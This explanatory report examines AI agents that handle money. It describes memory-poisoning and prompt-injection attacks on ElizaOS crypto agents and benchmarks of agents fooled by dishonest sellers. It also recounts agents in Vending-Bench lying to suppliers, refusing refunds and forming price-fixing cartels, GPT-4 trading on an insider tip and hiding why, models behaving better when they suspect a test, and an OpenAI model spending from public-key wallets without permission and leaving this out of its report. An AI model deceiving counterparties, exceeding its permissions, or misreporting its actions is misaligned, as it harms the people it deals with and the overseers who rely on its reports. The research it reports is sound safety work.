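Patlan and colleagues, of Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, began with a crude attack on ElizaOS. They gave an agent a wallet and an X account, then replied to it on X, asking it to send 0.001 ETH, a small sum in Ethereum's currency, to another wallet. The agent sent it, first on a test network and then with real money. The attack stopped working after the team put markers around all text from outside and told the model to treat the marked text as untrusted data.

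However, the defence failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer. ElizaOS saves its past interactions in a database and shows them to the model again later. A malicious request looked normal next to a record of a similar one that had gone through. So the researchers tried forging the record:

1. On the chat platform Discord, an attacker sent the agent a long message. It contained an invented history of earlier exchanges, including directions about where to send money, and ended with a harmless question about flowers.
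2. The agent answered the question about flowers and saved the whole message.
3. Later, another user asked the agent on X to make a transfer.
4. The agent retrieved the false history and sent the money to the attacker's address.

The agent used one shared memory for all its users, so a single message could redirect the payments of people on another platform. The victim made no mistake and never saw the message that caused the loss.

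The team also planted a false instruction by writing directly to an agent's database, and the agent again sent a transfer to the wrong address. Writing to the database requires access that outsiders should not have, so this attack belongs with the break-ins, whereas the Discord attack needed only permission to send a message.

Patlan and colleagues tested how far this generalised with a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks, such as trading and voting, and over 500 attacks. They ran the main tests on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Prompt injection became much less effective as the models improved, and almost never worked on Sonnet 3.7. False memories still worked 55.1% of the time on the strongest model. A system prompt that required the user's confirmation before any transaction did not reliably stop these attacks, because a forged memory can include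 a false record of the user's approval.

The benchmark inserted the false entry into the agent's history for the attacker, so the 55.1% figure applies only once the entry is in place. A complete attack is less likely to succeed, because the attacker must also get the entry stored. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may not be as vulnerable.

Retraining helped much more than warnings did. The team trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples that included false memories, which cut the success rate of attacks on simple one-step tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%. But the training and test attacks were of the same general kind, and an attacker who knew about the training would presumably try a different kind.

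### Fake shops and dishonest sellers

An attacker can mislead an agent with ordinary false information, without planting instructions for it to follow. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. A larger retailer, Next, bought it, and its separate website disappeared. Fraudsters put up copies to catch people still looking for the brand. In June, Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, reported that ChatGPT was listing several of these copies when people asked it for shopping advice. When Ask Silver asked for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags, ChatGPT replied with products, prices and links, some of which led to fake shops offering up to 80% off, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*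 (2026) treats the case as a sign of where fraud is heading.

According to TechSpot, Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone may have "poisoned" the material behind ChatGPT with cloned pages. Jones also pointed out that Russell & Bromley no longer had an official site, though customers were probably still searching for one. That alone might explain the incident, since the copies had no genuine site to compete with.

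In this case ChatGPT controlled no money, so the fraud relied only on its advice. The customer still had to open the site and pay, and could have noticed the odd web address or the huge discount. A financial agent that paid on the customer's behalf would remove this last chance for the customer to catch the fraud.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests by the company Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. When chatbots showed a risky site, they recommended it in 57% of answers and warned the shopper away in only 9%. Results were worst for smaller brands. Some of the sites Podqi counted as risky sold knock-offs rather than taking payment and sending nothing.

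Shopping agents do not always recognise a bad offer. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports on 6,156 Christmas shopping runs by nine AI models. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, and Claude Opus was the only one that never did.

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) found a similar spread when they tested 12 recent models with real payments. The agents had to buy financial data from simulated sellers within a budget, paying in a dollar stablecoin through x402. Some sellers charged twice for the same data, quoted more than their listed price, or delivered the wrong thing. Some payees also had names similar to the correct payee's. A bookkeeper could catch the two most common tricks by checking the receipts and the price list.

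Nine of the 12 models fell for a trick at least once, all except GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Luna fell for 28.1% of the tricks it faced and DeepSeek V4 Pro for 31.4%. When a seller asked for a second payment, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. They also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the listed price. Models from the same company could behave in opposite ways, as when Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine.

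The benchmark measures whether an agent accepts dishonest charges, which is not quite the same as how much money it loses. In one of its nine errors, Sonnet paid a repeat charge of a tenth of a cent. Opus refused the charge and bought the same data from another seller for a full cent, so Sonnet's error saved money. Each model tried each task only once, so small differences between models are unreliable. The researchers work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway through which the models ran.

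### Persuasion by the other side

A seller's agent can also talk to the buyer's agent, which gives it more chances to mislead. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents represented both the customers and the businesses. Each customer wanted either Mexican food or a contractor, and asked for one to three items plus one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

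The benefit of a purchase to the customer was

value × fit − price,

where fit was 1 if the business met every requirement and 0 if it did not. The value was twice the average price of the items. If a meal usually cost $12, then paying $12 for the right one left the customer $12 better off. Paying $12 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating left the customer $12 worse off.

The team ran the market with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as several smaller models that anyone can download. To test manipulation, they had some businesses put false claims or prompt injections in their descriptions. The false claims included fake awards, fake reviews and scare stories about competitors, and the prompt injections were either mild or strong.

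Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted manipulation, although the strong injection shifted some of Gemini's restaurant orders. The injections often redirected every payment from agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were also especially prone to believe fake awards and reviews, a kind of deception that works on people too.

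Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, which a seller could exploit without lying. The agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted nearly all the lies, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

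A customer who takes the first of several equally good offers is no worse off, so these percentages do not measure a loss. The danger is that an agent could accept a poor offer because it arrived before a better one. Another of the team's experiments shows some sign of this. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made its result worse.

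Customers can manipulate a company's agent too. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested service agents against simulated customers who used prompt injection to extract money or favours. The customers succeeded about 56% of the time with airline support, 28% with a hotel front desk, and 13% to 17% with a bank, a car dealer and a shopping hotline. Perhaps the airline agent did worst because airline staff can offer many remedies, such as refunds, upgrades and free rebooking. If so, this matches the pattern with the shopping agents, where more discretion gave attackers more options to exploit.

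### Will better models solve this?

There are fairly strong reasons for optimism. The best models of late 2026 resisted nearly every trick in the *Agent Money Benchmark*, and plain prompt injection was already failing against the strongest model in the ElizaOS study. If this continues, a good agent might become as hard to manipulate as a careful accountant.

Most tests use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can revise one that fails. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed when they can be revised. They tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, each with an injection from their collection. If an injection failed, one AI model analyzed the failure and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last column covers only attacks that had to change something, such as a file or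 a message, rather than just alter the agent's answer. An attack that made an agent send money would be of this kind.

| Model under attack | Original injection | Up to 64 attempts | Up to 64 attempts, attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
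| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

Results in the first column do not reliably predict those in the others. Kimi K2 appeared more than three times as safe as Sonnet 5 against the original injections, but after revision, attacks on Kimi K2 nearly always succeeded, while attacks on Sonnet 5 mostly failed.

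A simple probability formula doesn't predict the second column either. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For GPT-5.5, with *p* at 0.49% and 64 attempts, this gives 27%, but the actual figure was 65%, presumably because the attacker learned from its failures. For Sonnet 5, the formula gives 73%, but the actual figure was 31%. Sonnet 5 seems to have resisted everything the attacker tried on many tasks, which is real progress. An 8% success rate for attacks that change something would still be far too high for an agent with a large balance.

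GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which did very well against dishonest sellers, did not face these revised attacks, and the sellers in the *Agent Money Benchmark* did not change their methods when a model refused. It is therefore unclear how much of the newest models' advantage would remain against a persistent attacker.

Recognising an attack does not always stop a model from following it. In a separate test, Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages as safe or malicious, and also to carry out a task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had correctly labelled the page as an attack when asked. Sonnet 5 both labelled and followed the injection on about 20% of pages. That is much higher than the 2.05% in the table, probably because this test counted any sign of following the injection, while the table counts only attacks that achieved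 their goal. Using a model to screen each page beforehand can also block harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate of the general-purpose models at this, wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven.

Attackers can avoid making all 64 attempts against the victim by buying access to the same model, practising in private, and publishing only the version that works. This is harder than in the experiment, because an outsider has to guess the owner's instructions and the agent's tools. It gets easier when many people run the same model in the same free framework with the default settings. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on 284 of the 1,024 tasks succeeded against all seven models, but they developed the attacks separately for each model. Their result shows that some tasks are easy to attack, but not how often one text would work on several models.

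Reuse means that a low success rate can still pay. The attacker's takings are roughly

agents reached × success rate × amount taken from each.

If a prompt injection reaches 200,000 agents, works on 0.5% of them and takes £40 each time, the attacker gets £40,000. Using a model that is fooled a tenth as often would reduce this to £4,000, but the total would return to £40,000 if ten times as many people used agents. An owner deciding whether to trust an agent with £40 can look at the success rate alone, and might reasonably accept the risk.

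Many owners will not use the best model. In tests by Chen, Hsieh and Fu, GPT-6 Luna cost about 7 cents per payment task and passed only two of the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 25 but cost $1.43 per task, too much for an agent buying data for a fraction of a cent. Safety need not be expensive, since GPT-6.1 Sol passed all 26 at 26 cents per task, less than some much weaker models cost. But owners would have to know which model to choose, and they could not tell from the price.

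## Deceit, illegal trading and price-fixing in pursuit of profit

An agent that makes a mistake or is tricked usually costs its principal (the person or firm it acts for) money, but an agent can also make money for its principal by cheating others. It might lie to a supplier, trade on a confidential tip, or agree with a competitor to keep prices high. In each case the agent pursues the profit its principal wants, but by means that the principal did not choose or that the law forbids.

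This section covers agents that knowingly deceive or break the law for profit without being told to. The agents in Anthropic's office shop nearly made an illegal onion contract by mistake, because neither of them had checked the law. The case would belong here if they had known about the ban and gone ahead anyway. The section does not cover misconduct that a user orders. If a trader tells an agent to buy shares before a secret merger becomes public, the trader is using the agent to commit a crime.

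Vague orders fall somewhere in between. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a test in which the agent was told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". Most employees would not take that as permission to cheat customers, though a few might. Tests with such instructions are better evidence of how agents behave for careless owners than for careful ones.

An owner has much less reason to look for this kind of fault than for a missing payment, because the account shows a healthy profit. The suppliers and customers who lose out have a reason to look, but they cannot see the agent's notes.

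### A tip about a merger

The best-known early test simulated insider trading. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 trade shares for an invented firm. A manager told GPT-4 that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, and GPT-4 searched for good trades but found none. Someone then gave it a tip about an unannounced merger.

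GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and nobody had told it to break the law or lie. In most runs it bought the shares anyway. It then usually gave its manager another reason, such as market trends, although its private reasoning had mentioned the insider tip. It made the illegal trade less often when the researchers reduced the pressure.

The researchers timed the tip to arrive just when every lawful option seemed to have failed. The experiment therefore showed that a model could do this without instructions, but not how often one would in an ordinary job. GPT-4 is also a very old model now.

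*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters et al., 2026) tested financial pressure in a setting closer to how people now use agents. Agents ran a simulated economy of small businesses, many of which went bankrupt because the agents coordinated badly. The pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose and how often, and their options included harmful ones such as dealing on the dark web. The team repeated the tests in December 2026 with 16 newer models, two of which had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The pressure in the 2023 simulation was scripted, whereas these agents got into trouble through their own poor management, which could happen to any agent running a business. The researchers still supplied the harmful options.

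### A year of selling drinks

Far more evidence comes from Vending-Bench, the simulated version of the office shop. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has a simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay this for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Under the instructions, only the final bank balance counts, so every refund lowers the score.

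In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the tests on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a prompt from one version under which less profitable agents would be shut down at the end of the year.

Claude Opus 4.6 drew attention in February 2026 for deception and price-fixing. According to Claude World, a fan site, it told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought "exclusively from you", while ordering from other suppliers, and got a 40% discount. Its end-of-year review listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. In the Arena, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reported that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*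 (2026) found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had between them formed cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Later models varied a lot. The balances in the table are averages from runs in which each model played alone, while the price-fixing took place in the Arena.

| Model | Price-fixing | Other deceit | Average final balance |
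|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Organised a cartel | Invented quotes, lied about refunds | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted an invitation | None in the prices it cited to suppliers | $7,524 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it | Misled its competitors | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Invented bids, broke 11 agreements | $11,182 |
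| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | Never lied | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered and rejected it about 30 times | Invented price histories, refused refunds | $9,235 |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Lied to suppliers and competitors, hid duplicate deliveries | $10,537 |

Most of these results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Models often misremember prices, so the firm counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one case that easily meets this standard, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and its supplier had refused its request for a discount. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the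 invented price, so the lie cut the cost of each soda by 26%.

Many human buyers bluff like this, and some owners would not mind. Other conduct is harder to excuse. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept selling stock that it had promised to withdraw.

GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, so cheating was clearly not necessary for success. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and made less than Opus 5, but the drop must have other causes, because the balances come from games with no competitors to collude with. Andon Labs noticed that Opus 4.8 showed none of the earlier models' deceit but sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. It may be a coincidence that the less deceitful model was also worse at noticing deceit, since this is only one pair of models.

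Some of the betrayals were dishonest but would have been good for real customers, because breaking a price-fixing agreement lowers prices. Quoting TechCrunch, Reece (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two other models, which were also buying drinks at $1.50, to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 also made price-fixing agreements and secretly broke them, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*.

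### What the models thought was real

Many of these models identified their environment as a simulation, including Opus 4.6 and, often, Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 sometimes used this as an excuse, reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as market stabilisation, which would give the model "plausible deniability".

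The results may be too pessimistic, because a model that cheats in the belief that nobody can be hurt may be no more dangerous than a person who bluffs at poker. Two findings are reasons to be cautious about this reading. First, Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, although defrauding an imaginary insurer would not have hurt anybody either. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided what was easy to detect more than what was harmful. Second, Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down some misconduct because it feared a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity.

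The other reason is that an agent can be wrong about what is real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout its year on Vending-Bench that it was in a test. It remembered details from the benchmark's own paper, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, and suspected its trading partners were fake. It was right that it was in a test, but real suppliers go bankrupt too. If an agent in a real shop drew the same conclusion, it might treat real customers as fake.

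Test results can also look too good if a model behaves well because it thinks it is being checked. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the instructions opened with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task unrelated to money, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

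Anthropic's audit found that in 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse.

Vending-Bench is therefore good evidence that models can think of cartels and false quotes on their own and carry them out competently, but it is a poor guide to how often they would do so when running a real business. The differences between models are also uncertain. In further simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a gap that chance could produce about one time in ten.

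### The arithmetic of undercutting

The models in the Arena formed an ordinary cartel by agreeing on prices by email. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. The prices from GPT-5.6 Sol's scheme can illustrate this.

Suppose two sellers each buy drinks at $1.50, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both charge $2.15, each sells 50 drinks at a profit of 65 cents each and makes $32.50 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.14 for a day, it sells all 100 drinks at a profit of 64 cents each and makes $64, which is $31.50 more.

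The next day, the other seller retaliates by charging $1.60, and the first has to match it. Each sells 50 drinks at a profit of 10 cents per drink and makes $5, which is $27.50 less than before the first price cut. If the price war lasts one day, the seller who started it is $4 ahead. If it lasts two days, that seller has lost $55 to gain $31.50, and would have done better to leave the price alone.

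Economists write this as a condition on patience. Let *C* be the daily profit from keeping to the high price, *D* the profit on the day of undercutting, and *P* the daily profit in a price war that never ends. If a seller values each day's profit at *δ* times the day before's, keeping to the high price pays when

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) ÷ (*D* − *P*).

Here that is 31.50 ÷ 59, or about 0.53. Almost any business cares about tomorrow's profit more than half as much as today's, so it would keep the price high if it expected lasting retaliation.

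Software makes undercutting even less attractive. If sales are spread evenly over 24 hours and the other seller's agent notices the cut within an hour, the gain shrinks from $31.50 to about $1.31.

The calculation shows only that high prices can last once both sellers expect retaliation. The sellers still have to arrive at those prices and expectations without discussing them. Economists long doubted that sellers could do this reliably, so experiments with algorithms attracted a lot of interest.

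### Prices that nobody agreed

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied an older and much simpler kind of AI called Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated value for each price it could charge in each situation. After charging a price, it moves the estimate towards

profit just earned + *δ* × best estimated value in the new situation.

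The program mostly charges the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. It has no model of competitors or price wars, yet pairs of these programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, prices stayed low for a while and then gradually returned to a high level, much like the retaliation in the drinks example.

Language models can collude on prices without having to learn it from scratch. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested this in a simulated market where two copies of GPT-4 each set a price in each of 300 rounds. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not communicate, and neither knew that its competitor was an AI. Their instructions were to maximise long-run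 profit and did not mention cooperation.

Customers in this market do not all rush to the cheaper seller. A seller with price *p*₁, facing a competitor with price *p*₂, sells

100 × exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) ÷ [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

units, each of which costs 1 to make. From this one can work out two benchmarks. If both sellers compete, each charges about 1.47 and makes a profit of 22.3 per round. If a single owner controlled both and maximised their joint profit, each would charge about 1.92 and make 33.7.

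GPT-4 set prices above the competitive level under both sets of instructions tested. One set repeated that the agent should avoid anything that would "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and noted that a lower price usually sells more. The first set led to higher prices than the second, with profits close to a monopolist's. Neither set would look suspicious to a lawyer, and a shopkeeper might choose between them without thinking about the difference.

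High prices alone do not prove collusion. Some of GPT-4's prices were above the level that would maximise joint profit, so it may have priced high partly because it was bad at finding the most profitable price. Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for reasons behind the prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the team reran the simulation from an earlier point with an agent's notes replaced by a warning about price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. This is fairly strong evidence that reasoning about retaliation affects the model's prices, though it does not show that such reasoning explains the whole markup.

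Agents can also avoid competing by selling different goods. In *Cournot* markets, sellers choose how much to produce, and the total output determines the price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models in a Cournot market with several goods divided the goods among themselves, which leaves each seller with less competition for the goods it sells.

Traders can collude over quantities too. Suppose two traders have both discovered that a share selling for £100 is worth £110. If both buy heavily, the price quickly approaches £110 and neither makes much. They make more if both buy slowly, at the expense of the people who sell to them too cheaply, but each is tempted to buy faster while the other holds back. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated such traders using algorithms that learn by trial and error.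 The algorithms sustained profits above the competitive level without communicating.

Fair Observer describes two ways they did so. One was retaliation, where a suspicious price movement triggered more aggressive trading. The other was a shared flaw in how the algorithms learned. An algorithm might buy heavily on a day when the market happened to fall, record a loss, and rarely try it again, even though buying heavily would have paid on average. If every algorithm has this flaw, they all trade cautiously and profit from one another's caution. This can happen without threats or retaliation, so looking for them would not reveal it.

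### How much carries over to real markets

The main objections to this research are that the algorithms need too much training, the competitors are too similar and too few, and the markets are too simple. The first objection applied mainly to Q-learning. Q-learning programs needed long, costly training and were easy for competitors to exploit, so few firms would have had reason to use them. A language model needs no further training, and a firm can put one in charge of prices with a paragraph of instructions.

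Copies of the same model might find it easier to coordinate because they tend to reason alike. However, Fish and colleagues also got high prices when the two firms used different pricing algorithms, and when they tested GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4. Opus 4.6's cartel in the Arena included Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Mixing models probably helps prevent price-fixing when one of them reliably refuses to take part, as GPT-5.5 did, because a single holdout can ruin a cartel in a market where most customers buy the cheapest drink.

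The number of sellers matters more. With ten sellers in the drinks example, each makes only $6.50 a day at the high price, and undercutting gains $57.50. A price war costs each of them $5.50 a day, so it has to last 11 days to cancel the gain, compared with two days when there are two sellers. Calvano and colleagues found that their result held when they changed the number of sellers, but this does not mean it would hold for any number. Tacit collusion is most plausible for products like flights on a route that two airlines serve, and much less so for phone covers, which many companies sell.

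Real markets also have new sellers, changing costs and customers who bargain. The laboratory results held up when the researchers added random noise and made the sellers unequal, but the experiments were still much simpler than a real market. There is less evidence from the field. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and others in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Those firms might have been planning to raise their margins anyway, or the software might simply have found prices that customers were willing to pay. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have started to use generative AI pricing tools, so better evidence may come soon.

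In a separate article for competition authorities, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues wrote that algorithmic collusion is a real risk but that its seriousness is hard to assess. That still seems about right for tacit collusion. The objection about training no longer holds for language models, but the doubts about larger and messier markets remain.

### A law that looks for an agreement

The main American law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European law also requires an agreement or a "concerted practice". An email from one vending agent to another proposing a minimum price fits these words well, at least if the law attributes the agent's acts to its owner. GPT-4's behaviour in the pricing experiment does not fit them, because the two sellers watched each other's prices and decided separately not to start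 a price war.

Courts had good reasons to leave tacit collusion alone. A petrol station owner can hardly avoid seeing the price across the road, and a judge cannot sensibly order the owner to ignore it. This gap in the law mattered less while people found such collusion hard to sustain. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, warned that algorithms could open "a backdoor through which firms could collude lawfully", possibly without knowing it.

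Some critics think "collusion" is the wrong word here. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how traders can have a secret agreement without an agreement, or do wrong without intent. The word does imply guilt, so the objection is fair, but the customer who pays 1.92 instead of 1.47 is still 0.45 worse off. Economists define collusion by its result, and algorithms can produce that result without the conduct that the law prohibits.

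Language models leave more evidence of their reasoning than Q-learning programs because they write plans in English, but those plans may contain nothing illegal. A human manager who writes "avoid a price war" breaks no law. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Yet a company could understand its pricing agent perfectly and still find no agreement to report.

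Regulators could instead test the pricing software by running it against a simulated competitor, cutting the competitor's price, and observing how the software responds. A matching price cut proves little, because honest competitors also match each other's prices. A short burst of low prices followed by a return to the old level would be more suspicious. The test would cover only the instructions the agent had at the time, and in the GPT-4 experiment a few harmless-looking words in the instructions were enough to change the prices.

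## Cryptocurrency and payments that cannot be recalled

If a company's pricing agent overcharges people, a regulator can order the company to switch it off and refund the money. This works because the company controls both the agent and the money. When an agent pays in cryptocurrency, the victim of a mistake or a fraud may be unable to find anyone who controls the agent or the money.

### Keys, smart contracts and final settlement

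A blockchain is a shared record of payments, copied across many computers with different owners. Each account has two linked numbers: a public key, which determines the account's publicly visible address, and a private key, which lets anyone who has it sign payments. The computers check that the signature matches the address and that the account has enough money, but not who signed or why.

Many wallets derive the private key from a list of ordinary words called a recovery phrase. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model used one of these phrases to spend tokens without permission. According to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026), OpenAI had asked the model to update a trading app and run it on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. The model needed tokens to pay the network's fees but had none, and it tried and failed to get free ones. It then wrote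 a script that checked 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, and paid the fees from an account that had enough.

The model had considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out three months later. The loss was trivial, but a network that carries real money would also have accepted the signature.

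A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. Suppose a buyer's agent puts $50 into a contract that pays a seller when a data file arrives. The contract cannot observe the file itself, so it relies on an outside service, called an oracle, to report the delivery. The seller gets the money only after the file arrives, and the buyer can't withhold it then. But if the conditions don't require the file to be correct, the contract will pay even for a useless one. In most cases nobody, including the person who wrote the code, can change it once it is on the blockchain.

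Settlement is final once the computers on the network have agreed on a payment and nobody can practically remove it from the record. Removing it would usually require control of most of the network. Reaching finality takes seconds on some blockchains and much longer on others, and the wait does not give the sender a right to cancel. As Algithami points out, pending transactions are publicly visible, so another trader can see an agent's order coming, buy first, and profit when the order pushes up the price.

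Suppose an agent sends $5,000 in ether, Ethereum's currency, to the wrong address, and the owner of the money doesn't know whose address it is. No bank can recall the payment, and if nobody has the key to that address, the money is gone for good. In theory, the network's operators could agree to rewrite the record, as Ethereum's did in 2016 after a very large theft, but they will not do it for $5,000. A victim of fraud can't recall a payment either, and the person who has the key is unlikely to give the money back.

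Cryptocurrency also makes it easy to give an agent full control of money. Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a blockchain requires none of the account opening, identity checks and decisions about liability that an agent faces in conventional finance.

### The argument that cryptocurrency creates new harms

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that agents with cryptocurrency can cause kinds of harm that agents with ordinary money cannot. They start from the premises that agents make mistakes, that criminals can direct them, and that training may leave them with goals nobody intended. Money helps with almost any goal, so an agent might collect it to pursue something else. Agents can also work faster than people and in greater numbers.

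Marino and Juels's next premise is that four properties of blockchains remove the usual ways of stopping or undoing harm. The table lists the harm that each property makes possible, using their names, and the main exceptions.

| Property | What it means | Harm it makes possible | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No bank or government can block a payment | Autonomy: nobody can halt a harmful agent's transactions | Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money; stablecoin issuers |
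| Immutability | Nobody can undo a payment or delete a contract | Autonomy: losses are permanent, and a fraudulent contract keeps finding victims | Contracts with a built-in off switch; very rare rewriting of the record |
| Pseudonymity | Accounts have addresses instead of names | Anonymity: investigators can't tell which agent acted, or whether it was an agent at all | Identity checks at exchanges; tracing through the public record |
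| Trustless trade | A contract guarantees payment once its conditions are met | Automaticity: strangers will work for an agent they know nothing about | The oracle that reports whether the conditions are met |

Marino and Juels illustrate the argument with an agent whose owner tells it to grow its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. The police cannot delete the contract and may not be able to trace the agent. Even if somebody shuts the agent down, the contract continues to take people's money. The agent could then use the proceeds to fund another contract that automatically pays a bounty for a crime.

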